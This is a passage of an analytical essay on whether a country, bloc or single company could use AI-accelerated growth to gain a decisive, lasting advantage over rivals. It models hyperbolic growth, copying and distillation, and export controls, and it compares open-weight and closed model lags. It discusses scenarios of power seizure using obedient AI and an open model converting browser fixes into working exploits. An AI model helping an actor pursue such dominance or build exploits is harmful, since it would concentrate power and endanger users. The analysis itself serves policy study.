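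The example starts at 60 per cent because of an objection that Davidson himself raises. The United States produces only about a quarter of world output. Countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow the United States. At p = 2, the American share would fall from 25 per cent to under 5 by the time the bloc had grown tenfold. A country acting alone can therefore outgrow the rest combined only if it starts with more than half of world output.

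Davidson thinks AI could quite plausibly lift the United States above half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he writes that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. Eight times 25 per cent is 200 per cent, so he presumably means that the ratio of American output to everyone else's would rise eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3. Hyperbolic growth can't produce that rise, because it puts a country with a quarter of the total at a disadvantage. To reach that share, the United States would have to use advanced AI while other countries lacked it.

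No country is self-sufficient, however. Making advanced chips takes many steps in many countries, and a country that stopped trading would have to rebuild the steps it lacked. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade cuts every country's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of world output and could still outgrow the rest, or it could use the threat of a break to get better terms of trade.

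This example assumes that the break hurts everyone equally. If the leader starts with 60 per cent of output and the others with 40, and the break divides the leader's output by three and the others' by two, both sides are left with 20 and the lead is gone. The recovery would also be slower than Davidson suggests. In his equation a smaller economy grows at a lower percentage rate, so an economy that had been doubling every year would need almost three years to recover from losing two-thirds of its output, compared with about a year and a half at a constant growth rate.

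He also objects that a majority bloc would set a precedent for its own breakup. Suppose that 100 people each control an equal share of output. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson finds two replies especially convincing: a shared ideology such as democracy might hold a bloc together, and a country's government could stop part of the country from breaking away. But the first reply applies to the United States and its allies, which together already produce more than half of world output but have no common government. The second applies to the United States alone, which produces less than half.

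Davidson concludes that the leading AI country, or a bloc around it, could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

### One company against the rest of the world

Davidson also asks whether a single company could do it, and judges this unlikely but strikingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which it might secure by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. It would then have to build up more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than the rest of the world owns before another company also automated AI research. Davidson puts the world's stock at about $400 trillion. If the company starts with $1 trillion and has nine months, its capital must double about every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512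 trillion.

He estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double after AI matched human workers. At that pace the company would have to keep its monopoly for nearly nine years. He later added that the relevant AI is the much stronger kind that would exist after a burst of software progress, which makes faster doubling more plausible.

Capital that doubles every month grows exponentially, so this scenario doesn't depend on hyperbolic growth in the physical economy. The company wins because nobody else can yet build machines that multiply so fast, and its advantage lasts only until someone can. A supplier such as ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, could also demand a large share of the profits, or wait and deal with the second company to automate AI research. Governments would have strong reasons to intervene, since industrial power on that scale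 could become military power.

### Chips against a head start

If λ is 1, the estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 imply a growth order p between about 1.2 and 1.5. At p = 1.2, a 5 per cent head start grows to only 21 per cent by the time the leader's software has become a thousand times as efficient. Measured at the recent pace of a threefold gain a year, the lead grows from about two weeks of progress to about two months.

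These numbers cast doubt on a view that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) attributes to people who expect one actor to dominate. In this view, once the pace of research depends only on how good the AI systems are, the first actor to reach that point can turn even a small lead into an insurmountable one. For equally matched rivals, this would require an exponent well above 1 and a great deal of room for improvement.

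Rivals are unlikely to be equally matched. In the research equation, a developer's rate constant rises with its compute C, because the same software running on more chips makes a larger AI workforce. At p = 1.2, a rival with twice the leader's rate constant eventually overtakes the leader unless the leader starts more than 32 times ahead.

The general rule for two developers who have automated all their research follows from comparing their relative growth rates, C^λ A^(λ−β). The rival with more compute eventually wins if the leader's head start in software efficiency is smaller than

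(ratio of the rival's compute to the leader's)^(r/(r−1))

The exponent λ matters only through r, because a low λ reduces the value of both extra chips and extra efficiency. The table gives the head start that a rival with twice the compute can overcome.

| r | Head start in software | Years of progress at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 64-fold | 3.8 |
| 1.25 | 32-fold | 3.2 |
| 1.5 | 8-fold | 1.9 |
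| 1.9 | 4.3-fold | 1.3 |

Twice the compute overcomes at least a twofold head start, however large r is. Weakly hyperbolic growth therefore favours the developer with more chips over the one that started first.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected that within a few years American algorithms would be worth as much as having a cluster of chips 10 or even 100 times as large, provided that China did not steal them. He also argued that China could build more power plants and data centres than the United States, since it had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. If r is 1.5, a rival would need only 2.2 times the compute to overcome a tenfold software lead, and 4.6 times to overcome a hundredfold one.

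Overtaking can take a long time, though. At p = 1.2, a rival with twice the leader's rate constant catches up after the leader has improved about 80-fold if the leader started ten times ahead, and about 5,400-fold if it started 20 times ahead. If progress stopped before then, the leader would still be ahead. The leader could also earn more money and buy more chips in the meantime, which would remove the rival's advantage.

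### Leads that grow through income

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the RAND Corporation, models this last possibility together with others. Its model tracks the gaps between a leading bloc and a following bloc in AI quality, in how widely they use AI, and in hardware. Sytsma says a bloc has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening the gaps and the follower cannot restore the balance soon enough to matter.

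He finds three ways for this to happen. In an intelligence explosion, the gap in AI quality widens itself. In a "development flywheel", wider use generates experience that improves the AI, which leads to wider use. In the third, income from AI pays for data centres, which allow more use and so more learning. The hardware shortage that should have slowed the leader then holds back the follower instead.

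The flywheel can work even if each gap would close by itself. Suppose the gaps in quality and use would each shrink by 20 per cent a year on their own. If the gap in use widens the quality gap at a rate m, and the quality gap widens the gap in use at a rate n, both gaps grow when m × n exceeds 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, as it would if m and n were both 0.25. Sytsma found that hardware usually becomes scarce as a flywheel's use expands, after which reinvested income becomes the main force.

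He ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen feedback strengths. In about half of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Of these runs, 96 per cent included a self-widening gap in AI quality. In about a fifth of all runs, the gaps closed.

The figure of one half depends heavily on the range of values that Sytsma chose, so it should not be read as a probability. He drew the rate at which the quality gap widens or closes by itself from between −0.30 and 0.50 a year, which made the gap self-widening in about five-eighths of the runs. Roughly four-fifths of those runs reached the 100-fold income gap, compared with about one in twenty of the others.

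The top of that range is also questionable. Sytsma estimated that automated research would widen the gap by about 0.53 a year, measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's AI quality to the follower's, and rounded this down to 0.50. But his model needs the yearly increase as a fraction of the gap's current size. The two are equal only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's AI is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

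His self-widening gap is not hyperbolic either, because the logarithm of the lead ratio grows exponentially, as it does under the law dx/dt = k x log x, so the lead remains finite at every date. With this feedback alone, a 5 per cent lead in quality grows to about 43 per cent after 20 years at a rate of 0.1 a year, but to about 1,400-fold after ten years at a rate of 0.5. Many of his runs also began with large leads. In the most extreme case, the leader gained a sevenfold advantage in one dimension during the head start alone.

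The results for countermeasures depend less on how often each kind of run occurred. Sytsma let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own, by slowing the leader's research and limiting its hardware. The strongest version prevented the 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of runs with one. Earlier action worked better. In a shorter article, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, he gives the median time to a 100-fold gap as about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without. Both are much longer than the months that military arguments often assume.

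### When progress reaches a ceiling

Software on a fixed stock of chips can't improve forever. When the leader reaches the limit, the follower is still one time lag behind, and it catches up once that lag has passed.

Suppose two developers have the same compute and one is six months ahead. Their software improves threefold a year until AI does all the research, and from then on it improves at an accelerating rate set by p. Progress stops when the software is 1,000 times as efficient as it was at full automation.

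| Growth order | Leader reaches the ceiling after | Lead ratio at that moment | Time the leader spends more than ten times ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 6.3 years | 1.7 | none |
| p = 1.2 | 3.4 years | 6 | none |
| p = 1.5 | 1.8 years | 94 | 6.6 months |
| p = 2 | 11 months | 550 | 6.6 months |

A higher exponent makes the lead much larger but hardly lengthens the period in which the leader can use it, which is about as long as the original lag. In every row, the follower reaches the ceiling six months after the leader.

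*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also starts its follower six months behind and lets it continue after the leader reaches an end point. The leader counts as keeping its lead if it stays ahead until that point. Staying ahead is a much weaker condition than dominance, which depends on what the leader can do before the follower arrives.

A country with an early lead in AI might keep its dominance by claiming resources that nobody yet owns. Davidson accepts that a country with 90 per cent of world output would lose that share once its technology stopped improving and the others caught up. But only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it is still unclaimed. If the country took 90 per cent of the solar system's resources while it was ahead, the others could later match its technology and still have only a tenth of the resources.

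Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 60 per cent of space. If each country took a share in proportion to its economy, expansion into space could make existing dominance permanent but not create it. Collecting a billion times as much energy would take about 30 doublings of the equipment, or 30 years at one doubling a year and two and a half years at one a month. A leader six months ahead would therefore have to enforce claims to resources it had not yet begun to use. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim sovereignty in space, but it was written before anyone could do much there. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends working out the rules for such claims in advance.

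### What a few months are worth

In his 2014 argument, Bostrom compares how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it with how far apart the leading projects are. If the transition takes days or weeks and the projects are months apart, the leader finishes before the next project starts. The last row of the table comes close to this. The leader's transition takes 11 months, and the follower does research at the old pace for the first six.

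Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and, by his figures, 20,000 to 50,000 people. He argues that a few years' lead in superintelligence could matter as much because AI would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. If the AI improved very quickly, he thinks a lead of months might be enough.

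In this argument, the size of a technological gap is the time lag multiplied by the speed-up in progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also forecasts about a century of technological progress in under ten years. At ten times the usual pace, a three-year lag equals 30 years of ordinary progress, a one-year lag ten, and a six-month lag five. For a three-month lag to match even the lower end of the Gulf War gap, technology would have to advance 80 times as fast as usual.

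Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used similar reasoning in 2019. As Sytsma notes, he argued that a decisive advantage could emerge even if AI improved gradually and continuously.

The argument that a lead of a few months would be enough is strongest where software alone can do the damage. Chan and colleagues say a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one in cyberspace, though they add that digital defences might improve just as fast. Aschenbrenner's other examples include swarms of millions of small drones and thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Factories would have to make these, even with perfect designs. If factories and robots double about once a year, as Davidson estimated, a few months would not be enough.

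Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence by finding hidden submarines, sabotaging launchers or shooting down missiles. A country needs only a few surviving warheads to deter an attack, so these methods would have to work almost perfectly. He cites Iran's attack on Israel, in which defenders intercepted "99%" of 300 missiles. At that rate, three of 300 nuclear warheads would get through. The Gulf War also differs from complete world domination, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition left Saddam Hussein in power.

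*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that very advanced AI could give a decisive advantage over rivals with today's AI, but doubts that it would do so over rivals only slightly behind. In the table above, a follower six months behind has software a sixth as efficient as the leader's at p = 1.2, and about 1/550 as efficient at p = 2. People who agree that the leading projects are six months apart can therefore still disagree about whether the leader would dominate, if they expect different values of p.

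Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that slightly weaker systems would come before very powerful AI and would already have sped up the whole economy, so the leader's rivals would also have strong AI. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, expected progress to come from many small innovations that organisations trade with one another, which would make it hard for one team to pull far ahead. Both men expected growth to accelerate but doubted that a single project would account for most of the acceleration. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly disputes the assumption that a national lead in AI would last, on the grounds that the technology spreads easily.

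Economic and military dominance can also exist without each other. North Korea produces well under 0.1 per cent of the world's output, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to attack. A country that had outgrown everyone else might still be unable to impose its will by force. Sytsma warns that a decisive economic advantage does not imply coercive power, and that his model leaves out alliances. A country with a short lead in hacking might disable a rival's army before that lead made any visible difference to national income.

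Rivals may also try to stop the leader before it becomes dominant. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a country that expects to fall behind might sabotage the leader's AI projects, or even attack them with missiles. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that rivals could threaten or take pre-emptive action if they foresee a decisive lead. The follower has most reason to act before the gap opens, when the leader's AI can't yet protect the leader. A leader that expected dominance within months would therefore have to protect its data centres while it was still only slightly ahead.

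## How copying and trade weaken a lead

A leader's discoveries usually spread to others. A follower that copies them doesn't have to make every discovery itself, so it may stay close behind even if growth is hyperbolic.

### Adding shared knowledge to the growth law

Let A be the leader's stock of knowledge and B the follower's. Knowledge can pass between them in two ways. A rival's ideas can make a developer's own research more productive, as a published training method does, and a follower can also copy finished results outright. Let s be the fraction of a rival's stock that helps a developer's own research, and c the share of the gap that the follower copies per year:

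dA/dt = k A (A + sB)^(p−1)

dB/dt = k B (B + sA)^(p−1) + c (A − B)

If s and c are both 0, each developer grows by itself, and a lead widens whenever p is above 1. If s is 1 and the follower copies nothing, both brackets equal A + B, so the relative growth rates are equal and the shares never change, however large p is, as in the industry that shares all its knowledge. Each developer speeds up its rival as much as itself, just as strands that pair with every type slow their rivals as much as themselves.

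Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how fast both are growing. Suppose the leader is ahead by a small fraction d, so that A = B(1 + d), and let g be the relative rate at which both grow through their own research. The leader's bracket is B(1 + s + d) and the follower's is B(1 + s + sd), so the leader's is larger by a fraction d(1−s)/(1+s). Raising both to the power p−1 multiplies that fraction by p−1. Research therefore adds g(p−1)(1−s)/(1+s) × d to the lead each year, while copying removes c × d. The lead widens only if

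g > c(1+s) / ((p−1)(1−s))

If c is 3 a year, for example, copying alone would halve the gap every 12 weeks. With p = 1.5 and s = 0.5, the threshold for g is 3 × 1.5 / (0.5 × 0.5), or 18 a year, at which both stocks double about every two weeks. Software that becomes three times as efficient each year has a g of only 1.1, and at that pace copying would shrink a 5 per cent lead to 0.3 per cent within a year.

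Nobody has measured s or c, so the next table shows how the threshold changes with s and p. Each entry is the doubling time below which a small lead widens, with c still at 3.

| Growth order | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1.2 | 17 days | 6 days | 21 hours |
| p = 1.5 | 42 days | 14 days | 2 days |
| p = 2 | 84 days | 28 days | 4 days |

The equations add the two stocks together as if they contained different ideas. If the follower knows nothing that the leader doesn't also know, its stock can't help the leader, and the threshold falls to c/((p−1)(1−s)). In the illustration, the threshold is then 12 a year, or a doubling every three weeks.

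Copying also limits how far a lead can widen once growth has passed the threshold. A lead ratio above 1 + g/c, where g is now the leader's growth rate, shrinks even if the follower does no research. If the leader grows at a rate of 18 a year, it can't stay more than seven times ahead. To stay 100 times ahead, it would have to double in less than a day. This limit probably favours the follower too much when the gap is very large, because a developer with weak staff or few chips may be unable to use what it copies.

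### Selling discoveries or hoarding them

Davidson's essay for Forethought treats the spread of technology as the most serious objection to his claim that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Countries behind the frontier, such as Japan and later China, grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology that others had invented. Davidson thinks OpenAI made systems like o1 much easier to reproduce when it announced o1 with a graph of how performance rose with computing power. Rivals can also train their own systems on the answers of any AI that a company sells access to, and can reverse-engineer chips, phones and robots.

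To stop this, a government would have to block sales that raise its own national income. Davidson expects that to take a large, coordinated effort, because companies in the leading country compete to sell abroad. He can imagine a small group making that effort after seizing power in the United States and using obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy. He considers it more likely that an alliance of democracies would do so, extending today's controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

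He also expects trade to spread the technology. Advanced AI would supply a great deal of thinking, which is worth most when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. American AI systems might therefore direct workers in German factories to build new kinds of robots, which could then build the next generation in Germany. Banning the sale of AI services abroad would cost American AI companies much of their income and might send their customers to Chinese rivals.

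However, where the robots are doesn't determine who controls them. Davidson leaves open whether American companies could keep most of the profits, buy up the world's factories, or instruct their AI systems not to help foreigners copy anything. He says diffusion is the part of his argument he is most uncertain about.

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a leader could hoard its discoveries. In his toy model, every project can use all public ideas plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with, even if the rest of the world together discovers far more. He thought investors or a government could support such a project for several years with little income from sales. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He acknowledged that Britain had tried and failed to keep its early industrial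 machines at home, but argued that a whole economy leaks more than one company does.

Paul Christiano objected that companies routinely pay to use one another's private technology. A project that sells nothing has less money to buy chips or its rivals' technology, so it falls behind those that trade. This objection is strongest where progress depends on expensive equipment, because a secretive project can't get a larger data centre through discoveries alone. A company can sometimes sell a service while keeping its method secret, as Google does with its search engine. This works less well for AI systems because rivals can use their answers as training data.

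Kokotajlo later withdrew a central argument of his post, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a project's secrets are worth three years of ordinary progress and everyone starts to discover ideas ten times as fast, rivals need only about four months to find as many. Kokotajlo had reasoned that a 30-year lead was enough for dominance in the industrial era, so a three-year lead would be enough at ten times the pace. But a three-year lead at that pace requires ten times as many secrets as a three-year lead at the ordinary pace.

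The lead in time shrinks because most of the leader's progress comes from ideas that everyone can use. In Kokotajlo's example, the leader produces 10 per cent of its new ideas itself and gets the rest from public sources. Its lead then grows slightly when measured in ideas but shrinks dramatically when measured in time. He still thought a company could gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30 per cent of the important research at the start of the acceleration.

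### Would copying speed up too?

Kokotajlo also disagreed with Davidson's essay, arguing that engineers who take a rival's product apart work at human speed, however fast the research that produced it. If the leader's technology advances at 100 times the normal pace, it makes 25 years of normal progress in the three months a follower might need to understand and rebuild a product, so the copy is obsolete by the time it is ready. He expected spying to decline as well, because once AI systems do the research, no human employee would know the important secrets.

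Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention, since a copier starts with more clues. He accepted that spying would decline but thought publications and products had spread more knowledge than spies had.

Davidson had assumed that the follower also had very capable AI, while Kokotajlo had assumed that only the leader did. Davidson then estimated that a six-month lead during a very fast burst of software progress would give the leader the equivalent of roughly 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much smarter. He agreed that copying could well be too slow in that case, but he expected the follower to have about equally good AI once software progress ran out. The follower might then have years of industrial growth in which to catch up. Kokotajlo expected the industrial growth to overlap with the software progress, leaving no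 such interval.

If research becomes 100 times as fast as it is now, g rises from 1.1 to 110 a year. With copying still at c = 3, the threshold in the illustration stays at 18, and a small lead widens. If copying becomes ten times as fast, the threshold rises to 180, and a small lead closes. Copying can therefore be slower than research and still protect the follower. With p = 1.5 and s = 0.5, a small lead closes as long as c is more than a sixth of g.

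A follower's ability to weaken a lead seems to depend mainly on its access to good AI. A follower that can rent a system nearly as good as the leader's best can use it to copy the leader's products, unless the developer forbids this and can enforce the ban. Enforcement would be harder for several competing sellers than for a single one.

### How far behind the followers are

The best public record of copying in AI compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, with closed models, which stay on their developers' computers. This is roughly a comparison between China and the United States, because most leading Chinese developers publish their best models and the leading American companies mostly don't.

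Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag the frontier with its capabilities index, and lists the results since 2025 in *Open-weight models*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and the UK government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describe separate tests of cyberattack skills. In the newest count, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

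| Published | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Epoch AI | general capabilities, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| May 2026, Epoch AI | general capabilities, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026, AISI | cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026, Epoch AI | questions about assembling IKEA furniture | about 7 months |
| October 2026, Barry | cyber index, best open model | 6 to 7 months |
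| December 2026, Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China | 93 days |
| December 2026, Raschka | Amazon Ergo, from the United States | 177 days |

These figures don't show a clear trend. Epoch's general lag rose slightly, while AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and a shorter one in 2026. All the results in the table are between 3 and 7 months.

Epoch's estimate that open models lag by four months depends on a generous definition of catching up. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. If the open model had to score higher, the lag would be six months. The average gap in scores over the same period implies a lag of more than eight months. It was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

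Other evidence suggests that the true gap is wider. Open models do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also mentions that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside providers to protect their questions, and faults at those providers can lower the scores.

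AISI's tests show how a short lag can hide a large difference in ability. On 70 separate cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models of February. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from November 2025. But in April 2026, two new closed models made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever observed. CAISI, AISI's American government counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open model for cyberattacks when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the April jumps.

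A follower some months behind can still be dangerous. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before users receive them in an update. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. A leader seeking to dominate would have to defend itself against rivals with this kind of ability even if they never caught up.

The lead among closed models also changes often. In the scores behind Epoch AI's May analysis, OpenAI led with GPT-5 in August 2025, Google in November, OpenAI in December, Google again in February 2026 and OpenAI in March. Two of the four changes involved margins of less than 1 point, while the uncertainty range around each score is about 10 points wide, so some of the changes may not be real. Still, no company was steadily widening its lead. Strongly hyperbolic growth without copying would have let an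 early leader do that, at least among companies with similar resources.

The contest between American and Chinese models looks less close. In November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a different index, compiled by Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The firm had recently added tests on which Chinese models fall slightly further behind. Raschka's figure of 93 days for the same Kimi model a few weeks later suggests that the size of the gap depends heavily on how people measure it.

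### Chips, distillation and export controls

The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, yet China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. China would probably be much further behind if its developers had to discover everything themselves.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind the US in AI and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow closely. One way to follow is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Chinese developers can also adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, or buy the same training data for less. They get further ideas from spies, blog posts and conversations at parties.

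Epoch's estimates of training compute fit this account. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2 on the capabilities index, slightly above the 147.4 of Grok 4, which xAI had released six and a half months earlier. Kimi K2.5 used an estimated one-ninetieth of Grok 4's training compute. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and Moonshot's own inventions may explain part of the difference. GPT-5, which scored 150, used an estimated 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5.

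Distillation may spread some abilities better than others. In August 2026 The Decoder reported a joint test by AISI and CAISI in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the best open model yet at cyberattacks but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the gap. That would make sense if the American companies restrict how much their public models help with cyberattacks, since a model trained on their answers would have few to learn from.

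American policy now aims at both compute and distillation. Tom's Hardware describes tighter rules on how data centres elsewhere in Asia may rent advanced chips to Chinese customers, and new defences at Anthropic against distillation. Reuters reported that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had delayed releases because it had less access to chips. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, is trying to move to Huawei chips. Tom's Hardware forecasts that these pressures could lengthen the Chinese lag to as much as nine months, but it made this forecast within weeks of the changes. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

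Export controls on chips lower the follower's k, while better defences against copying lower c and s. Only the defences change the threshold for a small lead between equals, but chip controls can create a lead that the follower then has to close by copying.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they can slow down for safety. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer.

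ChinaTalk concludes that slowing American companies by limiting their compute or methods would erase a good part of their lead but probably not all of it, partly because a follower that learns from the leader also slows when the leader does. In the equations, a follower that only copies can approach the leader but never pass it. Chinese developers also do their own research, so they could pass a leader that stopped for long enough.

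### A steady lag and faster growth

The measured lags have stayed between three and ten months, but a developer could still pull far ahead. Hyperbolic growth also predicts a constant lag in time between two equal rivals that never copy each other. At the recent pace of a threefold gain in software efficiency per year, a four-month lag means the leader's software is 1.4 times as efficient as the follower's. If both improved ten times as fast and the lag remained four months, the leader's would be 39 times as efficient.

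Copying would prevent that, but the lead could still grow while the lag shrank. The next table follows a developer that does no research and copies at a rate of 3 times the gap per year. This rate is illustrative, but it happens to produce a lag close to Epoch's.

| Leader's pace of improvement | Lead ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| threefold a year | 1.4 | 104 days |
| ten times as fast | 4.7 | 51 days |
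| 100 times as fast | 38 | 12 days |

Someone counting only days would think the follower was catching up. The lead ratio would stay at 1.4 only if copying sped up as much as research did.

The measured lags also come from a period when people did most of the research and moved between companies, and when developers sold their best models soon after finishing them. These conditions could change. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low because leading companies don't always release their most capable models, possibly for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. For example, it lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased.

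ChinaTalk expects longer delays before release to preserve the true American lead, or even widen it, because Chinese developers would have less to follow. If companies used each model for their own research for six months before releasing it, a developer that learned only from released models would fall a further six months behind. At a threefold gain per year, that would multiply the lead ratio by 1.7. If progress were ten times as fast, it would multiply the ratio by 243. The lag measured between released models would not change.
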